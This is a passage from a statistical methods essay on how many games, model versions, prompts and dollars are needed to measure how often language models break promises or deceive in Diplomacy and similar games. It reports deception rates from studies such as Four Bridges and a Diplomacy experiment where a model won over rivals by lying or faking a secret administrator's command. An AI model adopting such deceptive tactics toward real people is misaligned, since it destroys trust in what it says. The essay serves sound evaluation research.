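| Unlimited | 6.5 points |

The standard error of the difference between families cannot fall below 8 × √(2/3), or 6.5 points, however many games are played. After adjusting for the design effect, 300 games from three versions give about as much information about a family as 13 games each played by a different version. With six versions in total, a t-test has only four degrees of freedom, so even with unlimited games the families would have to differ by about 18 points for the result to be significant.

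Adding versions helps far more. With eighty games per family, the standard error is about 6.9 points if three versions share the games, but 4.3 points if ten versions play eight each. However, a developer may not have ten versions available at once.

The 8-point spread is an assumption, and the actual spread can be much larger. In *Four Bridges*, the three Claude models were deceptive in 100%, 100% and 59% of runs. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models were deceptive in 90% and 6% of runs, and the overall average implies about 51% for the third. The family averages are therefore about 86% for Claude and 49% for GPT.

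If all 147 runs per family were independent, that 37-point gap would be more than seven standard errors. If each model version instead counts as one observation, the standard error is about 28 points and the p-value is about 0.27. The data are good evidence that these particular Claude models deceived more often in this game, but weak evidence about Claude models in general.

Model families may still have a character that persists across versions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which studied models in simulated nuclear crises, reports "striking parallels" with the personalities that Payne and Alloui-Cros had found in an earlier generation of models. In that earlier work, Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were very cooperative and Claude was flexible. If developers do pass on such traits, versions differ less, and testing three of them gives a more precise estimate of a family's behavior.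 But this was a loose comparison of descriptions, and three personalities assigned to three developers at random would all match one time in six.

### Prompts, harnesses and hosted models

Prompts can change a model's behaviour as much as partners can, and they affect some models more than others. When *Four Bridges* told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, but Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. When it instead told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's rate changed substantially, falling to 76%. Both results would have been hard to predict from the original games.

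Skill at Diplomacy also depends on the prompt. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that aggressive instructions turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a serious contender, while Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong without them. A ranking of the two models would therefore depend on the researcher's prompt.

Small details in a prompt can also change how models behave. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), none of the baseline games played by Anthropic's Sonnet model ended in war, but all of the games did when the agents were told that play would last exactly ten periods. The Diplomacy harness of Duffy and colleagues gives players the year the game will end. This could raise betrayal rates in the last few years of the game, although nobody seems to have tested it.

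Suppose that changing the prompt shifts a model's betrayal rate by an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 6 points. If two models play 40 games each under one prompt, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 9.1 points as an estimate of the difference over all reasonable prompts. If each model instead plays ten games under each of four prompts, the standard error falls to 5.4 points. The prompts should differ only in wording, because a prompt that calls for aggression measures a different behavior and should not be averaged with neutral ones.

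The harness is another choice that repeated games leave fixed. Evidence on its effect comes mostly from tests of skill:

- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another.
- *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses. Depending on the harness, scores differed from each model's own average with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 4.7 points.
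- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered much more, with a range of effects 5.2 times as large as that of the harness.

The harness could matter more for promises, because it also supplies the model's memory. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the instructions for summarising negotiations state that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. If the model leaves a promise out of its summary, it may break that promise because it no longer has a record of it. A different harness might keep the promise in the model's context and produce a lower betrayal rate from the same model.

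The company running a hosted model can also change the model's settings without changing its name. *Four Bridges* used an intermediary service that did not reveal the settings, and it warns that anyone who repeats the study may not get the same configuration. Researchers can reduce the problem by naming dated releases, as Duffy and colleagues did when they listed the May and June 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro separately. Replaying some early games at the end of a study can also help show whether the results have drifted.

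Sampling all of these choices thoroughly would be impractical. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over prompt wordings and repeated runs. For choices such as the temperature or the scoring method, it advises either averaging over several designs or reporting how much the result changes between them. Two harnesses are too few for a good estimate of how much harnesses vary, but comparing them can show that a result depends on one of them.

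### When none of this is needed

A narrow claim arguably doesn't require any of these extra samples. For example, a researcher might claim that the 14 May 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4 breaks between 30% and 40% of its promises when it plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small with a stated prompt and harness. This claim specifies the version, the prompt and the opponents, so only the course of the game can vary. The spread between games is therefore the only sampling error that matters.

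The reply is correct, and narrow claims can be useful. A developer that wants to know whether an update made a model less reliable can run both versions through one fixed test, where variety would only add noise. Someone who plans to deploy a particular model with a particular prompt has little need to know how it behaves with other prompts.

Few readers care how one release of Claude treats Devstral-Small in particular, and people tend to omit these conditions when they call the model treacherous or loyal. To support a claim about opponents in general, an author needs results against several kinds of opponent. Generalizing from a dated release to "Claude" requires results from several versions, and there usually aren't enough of them.

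## Calculating the number of games

Suppose one model breaks 40% of its promises and another breaks 50%. A study needs about 46 games per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming 50 promises per game and a correlation of 0.1 between promises in the same game. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games per model.

The figure of 46 allows only for variation from game to game, not for other opponents, prompts or model versions.

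### What to decide first

The calculation needs four inputs:

1. The claim. Estimating one model's rate, comparing two models and showing that a model almost never betrays each require a different formula.
2. The smallest difference that matters, written Δ. This depends on the purpose of the study, so statistics can't supply it. Someone choosing a model to negotiate contracts might care about 5 points, while a journalist calling one model treacherous and another loyal should probably have at least 20 in mind.
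3. The standard deviation of the results from game to game, written s.
4. The acceptable error rates. The examples below use the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

### The formula for two models

Suppose each model plays n games and the researcher calculates one betrayal rate per game. If the rate has a standard deviation of s across games for every model, each model's average has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two separately tested models has a standard error of s√(2/n).

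The observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It varies from study to study around the true gap Δ, and in 80% of studies it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below Δ. For 80% power, Δ therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

Δ = 2.80 × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × s²/Δ² ≈ 16 s²/Δ² games per model

Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third to the number of games. If the two models have different standard deviations, the sum of their variances replaces 2s², so at 80% power n = 7.85 × (s²(A) + s²(B))/Δ². Miller derives a more general formula for tests in which both models answer the same questions, possibly several times each.

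### Required games for betrayal rates

For betrayal rates, s follows from the correlation between promises. With m promises per game, an overall rate p and an intraclass correlation ρ,

s² = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

This is the variance of per-game rates given in the discussion of clustering. With 50 promises per game and ρ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.118. A rate of 40% gives s² = 0.24 × 0.118 = 0.0283, which is a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points. A rate of 50% gives s² = 0.0295. Detecting the difference between these rates takes 7.85 × (0.0283 + 0.0295)/0.1² = 45.4 games, which rounds up to 46.

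Estimating a single rate is simpler, because there is no second model and no statistical power to consider. For a 95% interval of ±w, the number of games needed is n = 1.96² × s²/w². Measuring a rate of 40% to within 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.0283/0.05² = 43.5 games, or 44, whereas eight games would be enough if promises were independent.

This table gives the number of games per model, again with 50 promises per game:

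| Goal | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a rate of 40% to within ±5 points | 8 | 15 | 44 | 116 |
| Detect 40% against 60% | 2 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Detect 40% against 50% | 8 | 16 | 46 | 121 |
| Detect 40% against 45% | 31 | 61 | 181 | 481 |

These numbers are slightly too low because they are calculated as if s were known, when the researcher has to estimate it from the same games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) calculates sample sizes for a paired comparison with and without a correction for this, which raises them from 12 to 14, 45 to 47 and 124 to 126. For two separately tested models, adding one game per model is usually enough, though the very small entries in the table need more.

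The number of promises per game matters less. For a comparison of rates of 40% and 50% with ρ = 0.1, the requirement would rise from 46 games to 74 if each game had ten promises, but would fall only to 39 if the number of promises per game were unlimited.

The formula also gives the smallest gap that an existing study could reliably detect. With eight games per model and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of the gap between 40% and 63% is about 8.3 points. Multiplying this by 2.80 gives about 23 points, or 25 after the small-sample correction. Duffy and colleagues reported a 16-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2. If that is the gap's true size, detecting it reliably would take about 18 games per model.

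### Where the standard deviation comes from

The required number of games is proportional to s², so a poor guess about s can make the planned number far too small or too large. In the earlier example, eight games were consistent with a true standard deviation of about 11 to 34 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take 20 games per model at the lower end and 185 at the upper end. A 15-game pilot with the same observed standard deviation would only narrow the requirement to between 24 and 111 games per model.

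Qiu tested such forecasts on maths problems built from shared templates. In most trials, pilots with six source questions gave forecasts of the score's spread that were between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 to 24 questions, the forecasts were between 12% too low and 16% too high. Results from other models can also help. On a set of programming tasks, public results from three earlier systems were enough to forecast the spread for a typical new system almost exactly.

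Without a pilot, a researcher has to take ρ from other studies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which studied AI agents working in software repositories, reports within-repository correlations of 0.155 for divergence, 0.082 for omission and 0.153 for repair. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence language models' judgments, found correlations of 0.066 within items and 0.026 within models. Based on these values, 0.1 seems a reasonable starting point for Diplomacy, although they come from different behaviours in different settings. A cautious researcher would also check whether the study would still be useful if ρ were 0.3.

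The calculation must also count games rather than promises, because promises within a game are not independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a power calculation that made the same mistake by treating pairs of results as independent. The study collected 468 pairs per model, far more than the calculation recommended, but the pairs came from only 36 tasks, and the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. One model showed an effect of 27.6 points, although the smallest effect the study could reliably detect for that model was 34.9 points.

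### Required games for scores

The same formula works for game scores. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the standard error of the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2 was about 2.44 points with 20 games each. That implies a standard deviation of 2.44/√(2/20), or about 7.7 points per game. Detecting a 3-point gap between two such models would take 16 × 7.7²/3², or about 106 games per model. Detecting the 0.65-point gap they observed would take more than 2,200 games per model.

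The number of games needed depends heavily on the models. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral-Small scored much more consistently, with standard deviations of about 2.3 and 2.5 points if the published ± values are 95% intervals. Detecting a 3-point gap between those two would take only about 11 games each. Scores also varied less in no-press games, where players can't send messages. The gap between o3 and Kimi-K2 in these games had a standard error of 1.34 points, so detecting a 3-point gap would take about 32 games per model.

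### Showing that betrayal is rare

The usual formula fails when a model never betrays. The observed rate is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero too, and the 95% interval has no width.

A better method asks how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. Let q be the chance that a model commits at least one betrayal in a game. The chance of n games in a row without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

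(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper limit is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact limits are:

| Games without a betrayal | Upper limit for the chance of betrayal per game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

It takes 59 games without a betrayal to conclude, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the chance of betrayal is below 5% per game. A two-sided 95% interval is stricter and would need 72. If one betrayal occurs, the one-sided test requires 93 games in total. The researcher should fix the number of games in advance, because adding games after each betrayal until the upper limit falls below 5% would make that limit too optimistic.

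The rule applies to games rather than individual promises, because promises in the same game aren't independent. Fifty-nine games with 50 promises each therefore don't show that the model breaks at most 0.1% of its promises. A very reliable model can also fail the test. If it broke 1% of its promises at random, it would break at least one in 39% of games with 50 promises.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge model's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of kept promises would report at least one false betrayal in 39% of a perfectly honest model's games. If the judge misses 10% of the games with a betrayal, the number of games needed rises from 59 to 66.

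Published betrayal rates range from 35% to 51%, so nobody is likely to see 59 games of Diplomacy without a betrayal any time soon. The rule is more useful for specific kinds of betrayal, such as attacking an ally in the first year.

### Comparing every pair of models

Seven models make 21 pairs. If all seven had the same betrayal rate and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, there would be a 44% chance of at least one significant result. Reporting only the most striking pair would then make a chance difference look real.

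The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each pair then has to reach 0.05/21, or about 0.24%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.04 standard errors. The number of games rises by a factor of

(3.04 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.9

Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 50% then takes 88 games per model instead of 46. If all seven models play in every game, the study needs about 88 games in total. Playing the 42-game rotation twice gives 84 games and a power of about 78%, which is close enough for most purposes.

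Holm's method is at least as powerful as Bonferroni's and protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which suits an exploratory study. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the pairs, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

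The correction for multiple comparisons is smaller when a researcher compares fewer pairs of models. Comparing six models with one reference model takes about 1.5 times as many games as comparing a single pair. A researcher who chooses one pair before playing any games needs no correction for that pair.

### Errors by the judge

A judge model that makes mistakes usually makes two models look more alike. Its sensitivity is the share of broken promises that it labels as broken, and its specificity is the share of kept promises that it labels as kept. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate the judge reports. For betrayal, it is

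reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, true rates of 40% and 50% become measured rates of 42% and 50%, so the gap shrinks by a fifth, from 10 points to 8.

The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a researcher who estimated s from a pilot labelled by the same judge needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many games. In the standard example, this raises the number from 46 to 72 games per model.

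The increase can be smaller if ρ = 0.1 describes the true promises instead of the judge's labels. Random labeling errors also make the real differences between games look smaller, which lowers s, so the number of games needed rises only from 46 to 50. But a judge may misread promises the same way throughout a game, for example because one player writes ambiguous messages, so it's safer to plan for the factor of 1.6.

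Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the reported rate by reversing the formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction turns a reported rate of 42% back into 40%. It doesn't restore the lost power, because it increases the standard error by the same factor as the gap. It also requires people to label some promises by hand to measure the judge's error rates, which adds uncertainty. With 100 kept and 100 broken promises labelled, a corrected rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about ±5 points even if the model played an unlimited number of games. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, much of this uncertainty cancels out of the difference between their rates.

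But the judge's error rates may differ between models. Suppose two models both break 40% of their promises and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both. If its specificity is 95% for a model that writes plainly and 85% for one that writes vaguely, the judge will report rates of 39% and 45%. Playing more games would not remove this false 6-point gap and would make it look more certain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for a judge's errors on two models can reverse the result of comparing them. In a test on biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's, where 1 is no better than guessing. The shared correction gave a confident difference in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model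 before trusting a shared correction. For Diplomacy, that means hand-labelling promises from every model in the comparison.

### Intervals for small samples

Most simple confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on small samples. They simulated 20,000 sets of yes-or-no results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 observations. Even with 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals made by resampling the data had similar problems.

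For a yes-or-no result per game, the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one is recommended. Suppose a model betrays an ally in seven of eight games. The ordinary formula gives an interval from 65% to 110%, although a betrayal rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 53% to 98%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered data, and clustered standard errors again gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model performed well at every size. Their example code would need a change for Diplomacy because its prior gives only about a one in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. With few games, the model would tend to exaggerate the variation between games.

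The t-distribution is usually adequate for betrayal rates. Each game's rate averages dozens of promises, so its distribution is much closer to normal than that of a single yes-or-no outcome. The t-distribution is inadequate when games contain few promises or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Readers should also check what a chart's error bars represent. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that AI companies often show one standard error either side of the estimate, which is only about a 68% confidence interval. If two such bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, compared with about 0.006 for two 95% intervals that just touch.

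### When the formulas don't fit

The formulas assume games of similar length, one result per game and a simple test. A real study may have games with anything from five to 80 promises, several types of opponent and a correction for the starting country. Researchers can then estimate the power by simulating the study. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure, which for two models with betrayal rates of 40% and 50% might work like this:

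1. Draw an underlying betrayal rate for each game. With ρ = 0.1, the rates come from a beta distribution with parameters 3.6 and 5.4 for the 40% model, and 4.5 and 4.5 for the 50% model.
2. Draw the number of promises in each game, perhaps from a pilot, and decide at random whether the model breaks each one, using that game's rate.
3. Run the planned statistical test on the invented data and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
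4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of successes is the power.

The researcher then changes the number of games until the power reaches 80%. If every game has 50 promises, the result should be close to the 46 games given by the formula, which provides a check on the code. Ten thousand repetitions are enough to estimate the power to within about one percentage point.

The simulation can include whatever the formulas leave out, such as Holm's correction or games that end early. But its results are only as accurate as its assumptions, so Card and colleagues advise trying a range of values for them.

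The number of games needed can depend heavily on the test. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports simulations in which 50 runs per condition gave a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of conflicting instructions, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length, which had more levels to compare.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with too few games will usually miss a real difference. When it does find one, it will probably overstate it.

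With eight games per model and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of the gap between 40% and 50% is 8.5 points. An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 × 8.5, or 16.7 points, to be significant. The true gap is 10 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least two thirds.

The average exaggeration follows from the normal distribution:

| True gap | Games per model | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
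|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 9% | 20 points | 6% |
| 5 points | 46 | 29% | 9 points | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 8 | 22% | 22 points | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 46 | 81% | 11 points | Almost none |

(The calculation treats s as known.)

Card and colleagues describe a similar case in natural language processing. A test with 500 examples had only 25% power to detect a 2-point improvement, and significant results exaggerated the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the power was nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a far worse case, a study with 6% power in which significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

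When the number of games is small, only a large difference can be statistically significant. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will therefore see mostly exaggerated differences, and journalists filter these further by writing about the largest. A large difference from a small number of games should therefore make readers more suspicious.

The exaggeration can also make the next study too small. A researcher who trusts the 16-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 would plan about 18 games per model. If the true gap is 10 points, that study has only a 42% chance of finding it, and a failure to find it would look like evidence that the models don't differ. It is safer to base the number of games on the smallest difference that matters, whatever earlier studies found.

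## Token cost and how to learn more per dollar

At December 2026 prices, a full-press game to the end of 1925 costs roughly $119 if Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, plays all seven countries, and about $2 if a cheap open-weight model does. A study that needs 46 games for each of two models could cost under $200 or about $11,000, so the choice of players affects the budget more than almost anything else.

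### The cost of one game

A game from 1901 to the end of 1925 has 25 years with two movement phases each, or 50 phases. With three negotiation rounds per phase, the harness calls each player five times: three times for messages, once to summarise the negotiations and once for orders. The total is

25 years × 2 phases × 5 calls × 7 players = 1,750 calls

This is approximate. If two countries are eliminated halfway through, the game needs 250 fewer calls. Retreats, new units and retries after malformed replies add calls.

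The token counts below are assumptions. Orders need the most input because the prompt lists every legal move.

| Call | Calls per game | Input tokens per call (assumed) | Output tokens per call (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 1,050 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Summary | 350 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Orders | 350 | 8,000 | 1,500 |

A game then uses 8.75 million input tokens and about 1.23 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a game played by seven copies costs about $119 ($70 for input and $49 for output). For a cheap open-weight model, DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists off-peak prices of $0.15 and $0.60, or $2.05 per game. These off-peak prices double during certain hours on weekdays.

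These estimates go out of date quickly because model prices change. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the previous Flash model at $0.22 and $0.66, at which the same game would cost a third more. TechNode (2026) reported the release of the new model, with its new prices, on 10 September. Fable's predecessor cost $10 and $50, the same as the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A game at those prices would cost $149.

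The biggest uncertainty is how much the models reason, because providers bill reasoning as output. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which tests models in several games, reports that in one of them Fable 5.2 used 7,727 tokens per turn, costing 29.5 cents, while Claude Opus 5.5 used 3,800 tokens, costing 6.9 cents. At list prices, more than nine tenths of Fable's tokens must have been output. If every Diplomacy call cost 29.5 cents, a game with seven copies of Fable would cost about $517 instead of $119.

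Caching reduces the cost of input. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work and charge less for that part. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) gives the cost in dollars as

C = [p(in) × (I − H) + p(cache) × H + p(out) × O] / 1,000,000

where I is all input tokens, H is the cached part, O is output tokens and each p is a price per million. Fable's cached input costs $0.20. If 60% of the input came from the cache, the game would cost $78.

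How much a cache can save depends on the order of the prompt's contents. In the prompt that Duffy and colleagues published, the player's relationships come before the order history, the map and the legal moves. The harness updates those relationships after each negotiation round, and a cache normally stops at the first change, so everything below them would be billed at full price. Moving the relationships to the end would fix this, but it might change how the models play, so researchers should do it before the study begins.

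Labelling promises costs money too. Tracking one player takes two calls in each of 50 phases, one to find a promise and one to check it, or 100 calls per game. That adds about 12 cents per game with the cheap model as judge and nearly $7 with Fable.

A few pilot games can replace all of these assumptions with measurements. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, calculates its costs from logged token usage. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* also gives 95% intervals for cost by resampling whole matches.

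### Reported costs

Duffy and colleagues paid between $15 (for Mistral-Small) and $250 (for o3) to test a model in 20 games, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. These figures are low because six of the seven players were always Devstral-Small, a cheap model about the same size as Mistral-Small. If the two cost about the same per player, the six copies of Devstral-Small would account for about $0.64 per game, leaving $11.86 for o3. Seven copies of o3 would therefore have cost about $83 per game, reasonably close to the estimate for Fable.

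Running the games can also take a long time. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. Ninety-two 36-hour games would take 138 days if played one after another, but games can run in parallel. DeepSeek's limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests would allow about 350 at once.

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports spending about $20,000 of API credits on a benchmark based on Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good team before the good players identify and execute its leader. Patel ran 386 games, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. The games cost at most $52 each on average, since the $20,000 also covers building the harness. The same sum would buy about 168 Diplomacy games between copies of Fable, or 39 if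 every call cost 29.5 cents.

Patel's results also show how much the number of games needed depends on the size of the difference between models. By his ratings, GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude Opus 4.6 in about 92% of games. If that is the true rate, nine games between them would have an 84% chance of showing a significant advantage. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, had 1,560 games among 27 models, but the margins of error on its ratings still ranged from ±46 to ±130 points. Its top eight models were within 71 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, a 71-point gap means the better model wins 60% of the time, an advantage that would take nearly 200 head-to-head games to detect reliably.

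Simpler games cost much less than Diplomacy. Shi and colleagues estimate that the experiments in *When Agents Lie* used 296 million input tokens and 76 million output tokens for 2,520 ten-round games with five players. At Fable's prices, that would be about $5,400, or $2.15 per game. The same money would buy 45 games of Diplomacy. A researcher who wants to know whether models keep their word in general, rather than in Diplomacy, may learn more from the simpler games.

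### Budgets for a 10-point and a 5-point difference

With 50 promises per game and a correlation of 0.1 between them, distinguishing a 40% betrayal rate from a 50% one takes 46 games per model, and distinguishing 40% from 45% takes 181. In the table, "frontier" means a model priced the same as Fable, and "cheap" means one priced the same as V4.1 Flash off-peak.

| Line-up | Cost per game | 10-point difference | 5-point difference |
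|---|---|---|---|
| Two cheap models, each against six cheap opponents | $2.05 | 92 games, $190 | 362 games, $740 |
| Two frontier models, each against six cheap opponents | $18.76 | 92 games, $1,700 | 362 games, $6,800 |
| Seven frontier models in the same games | $119 | 46 games, $5,500 | 181 games, $21,500 |

These budgets exclude judging and any correction for comparing many pairs. Long reasoning would multiply the last row by about four.

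The high cost in the last row covers seven models. Testing each of them separately against six cheap opponents would take 322 games and cost about $6,000. A researcher who wants to compare seven frontier models may as well have them play each other, because every expensive call then comes from a model under study.

Cheap opponents save money when only one or two models are of interest, but the results then support a narrower claim. Using six different cheap models as opponents costs no more than using six copies of one, and it broadens the claim somewhat.

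### Shorter games

Playing twice as many games at half the length costs the same but usually gives a more precise betrayal rate. With ρ = 0.1, the variance of one game's rate is proportional to 0.118 for a game with 50 promises and 0.136 for a game with 25. Averaging two of the shorter games gives 0.136 / 2 = 0.068, which is 42% less than 0.118.

By this arithmetic, even shorter games are better still. The table covers two frontier models, each against six cheap opponents, with one promise per phase and a 10-point difference to detect:

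| Last year played | Promises per game | Games per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 50 | 46 | $1,730 |
| 1912 | 24 | 53 | $950 |
| 1905 | 10 | 74 | $560 |
| 1901 | 2 | 212 | $320 |

The last row shows the flaw in the argument. A study that stops after 1901 measures promises made in the opening, when most players still have neutral centres to take and little reason to attack an ally. Suppose a model makes equally many promises in each half of a game, and breaks 30% of them in the first half and 50% in the second. Its rate for the whole game is 40%, but short games would give 30%, however many the researcher played.

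The right length depends on which promises the claim is about. If the claim is about late-game betrayal, the early years are a fixed cost that the researcher pays before collecting any useful data. Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation:

best m = √[(F/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here F is the cost of reaching the first useful promise and c is the cost of each promise after that. To study promises from 1915 on, a researcher must first run 28 phases. With ρ = 0.1 and one promise per phase, the best number of further phases is √(28 × 9), or about 16, so each game should run to the end of 1922.

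A compromise is to play every game to 1912 and continue a third of them to 1925, which costs about 35% less than finishing them all. The researcher must choose those games at random, because continuing the most dramatic ones would bias the late-game rate. The prompt should also state the same final year in every game. Otherwise, any tendency to betray allies shortly before the end would appear in 1912 in some games and 1925 in others.

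### Replaying saved positions

Researchers can avoid paying for the early years of a game by starting from a saved position. Duffy and colleagues call this critical state analysis. They replay a single phase 30 to 120 times, which takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed for the same number of games played to 1930. With small models, 120 replays cost them less than $10.

One experiment used a position in spring 1920 in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy. Mistral-Small played all the other countries. The model playing Turkey was told to win them over by one of six methods, with 20 runs of the negotiations for each method. Pretending to have a secret administrator's command worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy and fairness rarely worked.

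Replaying one position works well for comparing prompts or tactics, because everything else stays the same. If a model breaks a particular promise 40% of the time, 120 replays will measure that rate to within about 9 percentage points, but they will show almost nothing about how often it breaks promises in other positions.

The number of distinct positions matters much more than the number of replays. Suppose outcomes in the same position have a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found for repeated attempts at one question. If each position comes from a different game, 120 replays are then worth:

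| Positions | Replays of each | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 |
| 24 | 5 | 40 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 |

Repeating a position is useful mainly when positions are scarce. With only 24 positions, five replays of each increase the effective number of observations from 24 to 40, but no number of replays could increase it beyond 48.

Replaying many positions costs much less than playing full games. With one frontier model and six cheap ones, a replay costs 28 cents, about 1/67 as much as a game to 1925. Distinguishing betrayal rates of 40% and 50% takes 385 independent promises per model, so comparing two models takes 770 replays, which cost about $220. Full games would cost $1,700 for the same comparison.

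The positions could come from existing games. Duffy and colleagues published scores for 12 models with 20 games each, and their public dataset may include all 240 games. If the correlation between positions from the same game is ρ = 0.1, two positions from each of 212 games would be enough.

However, a model that takes over a saved position inherits alliances it didn't make and a diary it didn't write. The position may include a trusting neighbour that an untrustworthy model would never have gained, or a conflict that a loyal model would never have started. Replays therefore measure how a model acts in given situations, while full games also measure which situations it gets into. A few full games could show whether the two methods rank the models in the same order.

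### Pairing models and dividing the games

Two frontier models can play in the same games, with five cheap opponents, instead of in separate games. Each shared game costs $35.46, slightly less than two separate games. The main advantage is that the effects of shared conditions cancel out when the two models are compared.

If promises by different players in the same game have a correlation of 0.03, the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.03 / 0.118, or about 0.25. The comparison then needs 34 games instead of 46 per model, and the total cost falls from about $1,700 to $1,200. But the correlation could also be negative, because a winning model may have good reasons to break its promises while the other model needs allies. With a correlation of −0.25, the study would need 57 games and cost about $2,000, so the correlation is worth checking in a pilot.

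Pairing also makes a comparison fairer. Clocktower Radio has each pair of models play mirrored games in which they swap teams. The good team won 60% of all games, so a model that played on it more often would look stronger than it is. Mirroring does little to reduce noise, though, because the team a model plays on accounts for only about 4% of the variance in who wins.

Playing equal numbers of games with two models wastes money when one is much cheaper than the other. If their results vary equally from game to game, the best number of games for each model is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per game. Against six cheap opponents, a game costs $18.76 for Fable and $2.05 for V4.1 Flash, so Flash should play about three times as many. Playing 31 games with Fable and 93 with Flash gives the same precision as 46 each and costs $770 instead of $960.

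### Adjusting for the strength of the board

Researchers can reduce the number of games they need by adjusting for measurable causes of variation between games. If those causes explain a fifth of the variance in betrayal rates, the requirement falls from 46 games per model to 37. The most obvious cause is the starting country, but it probably explains less than a fifth of the variance.

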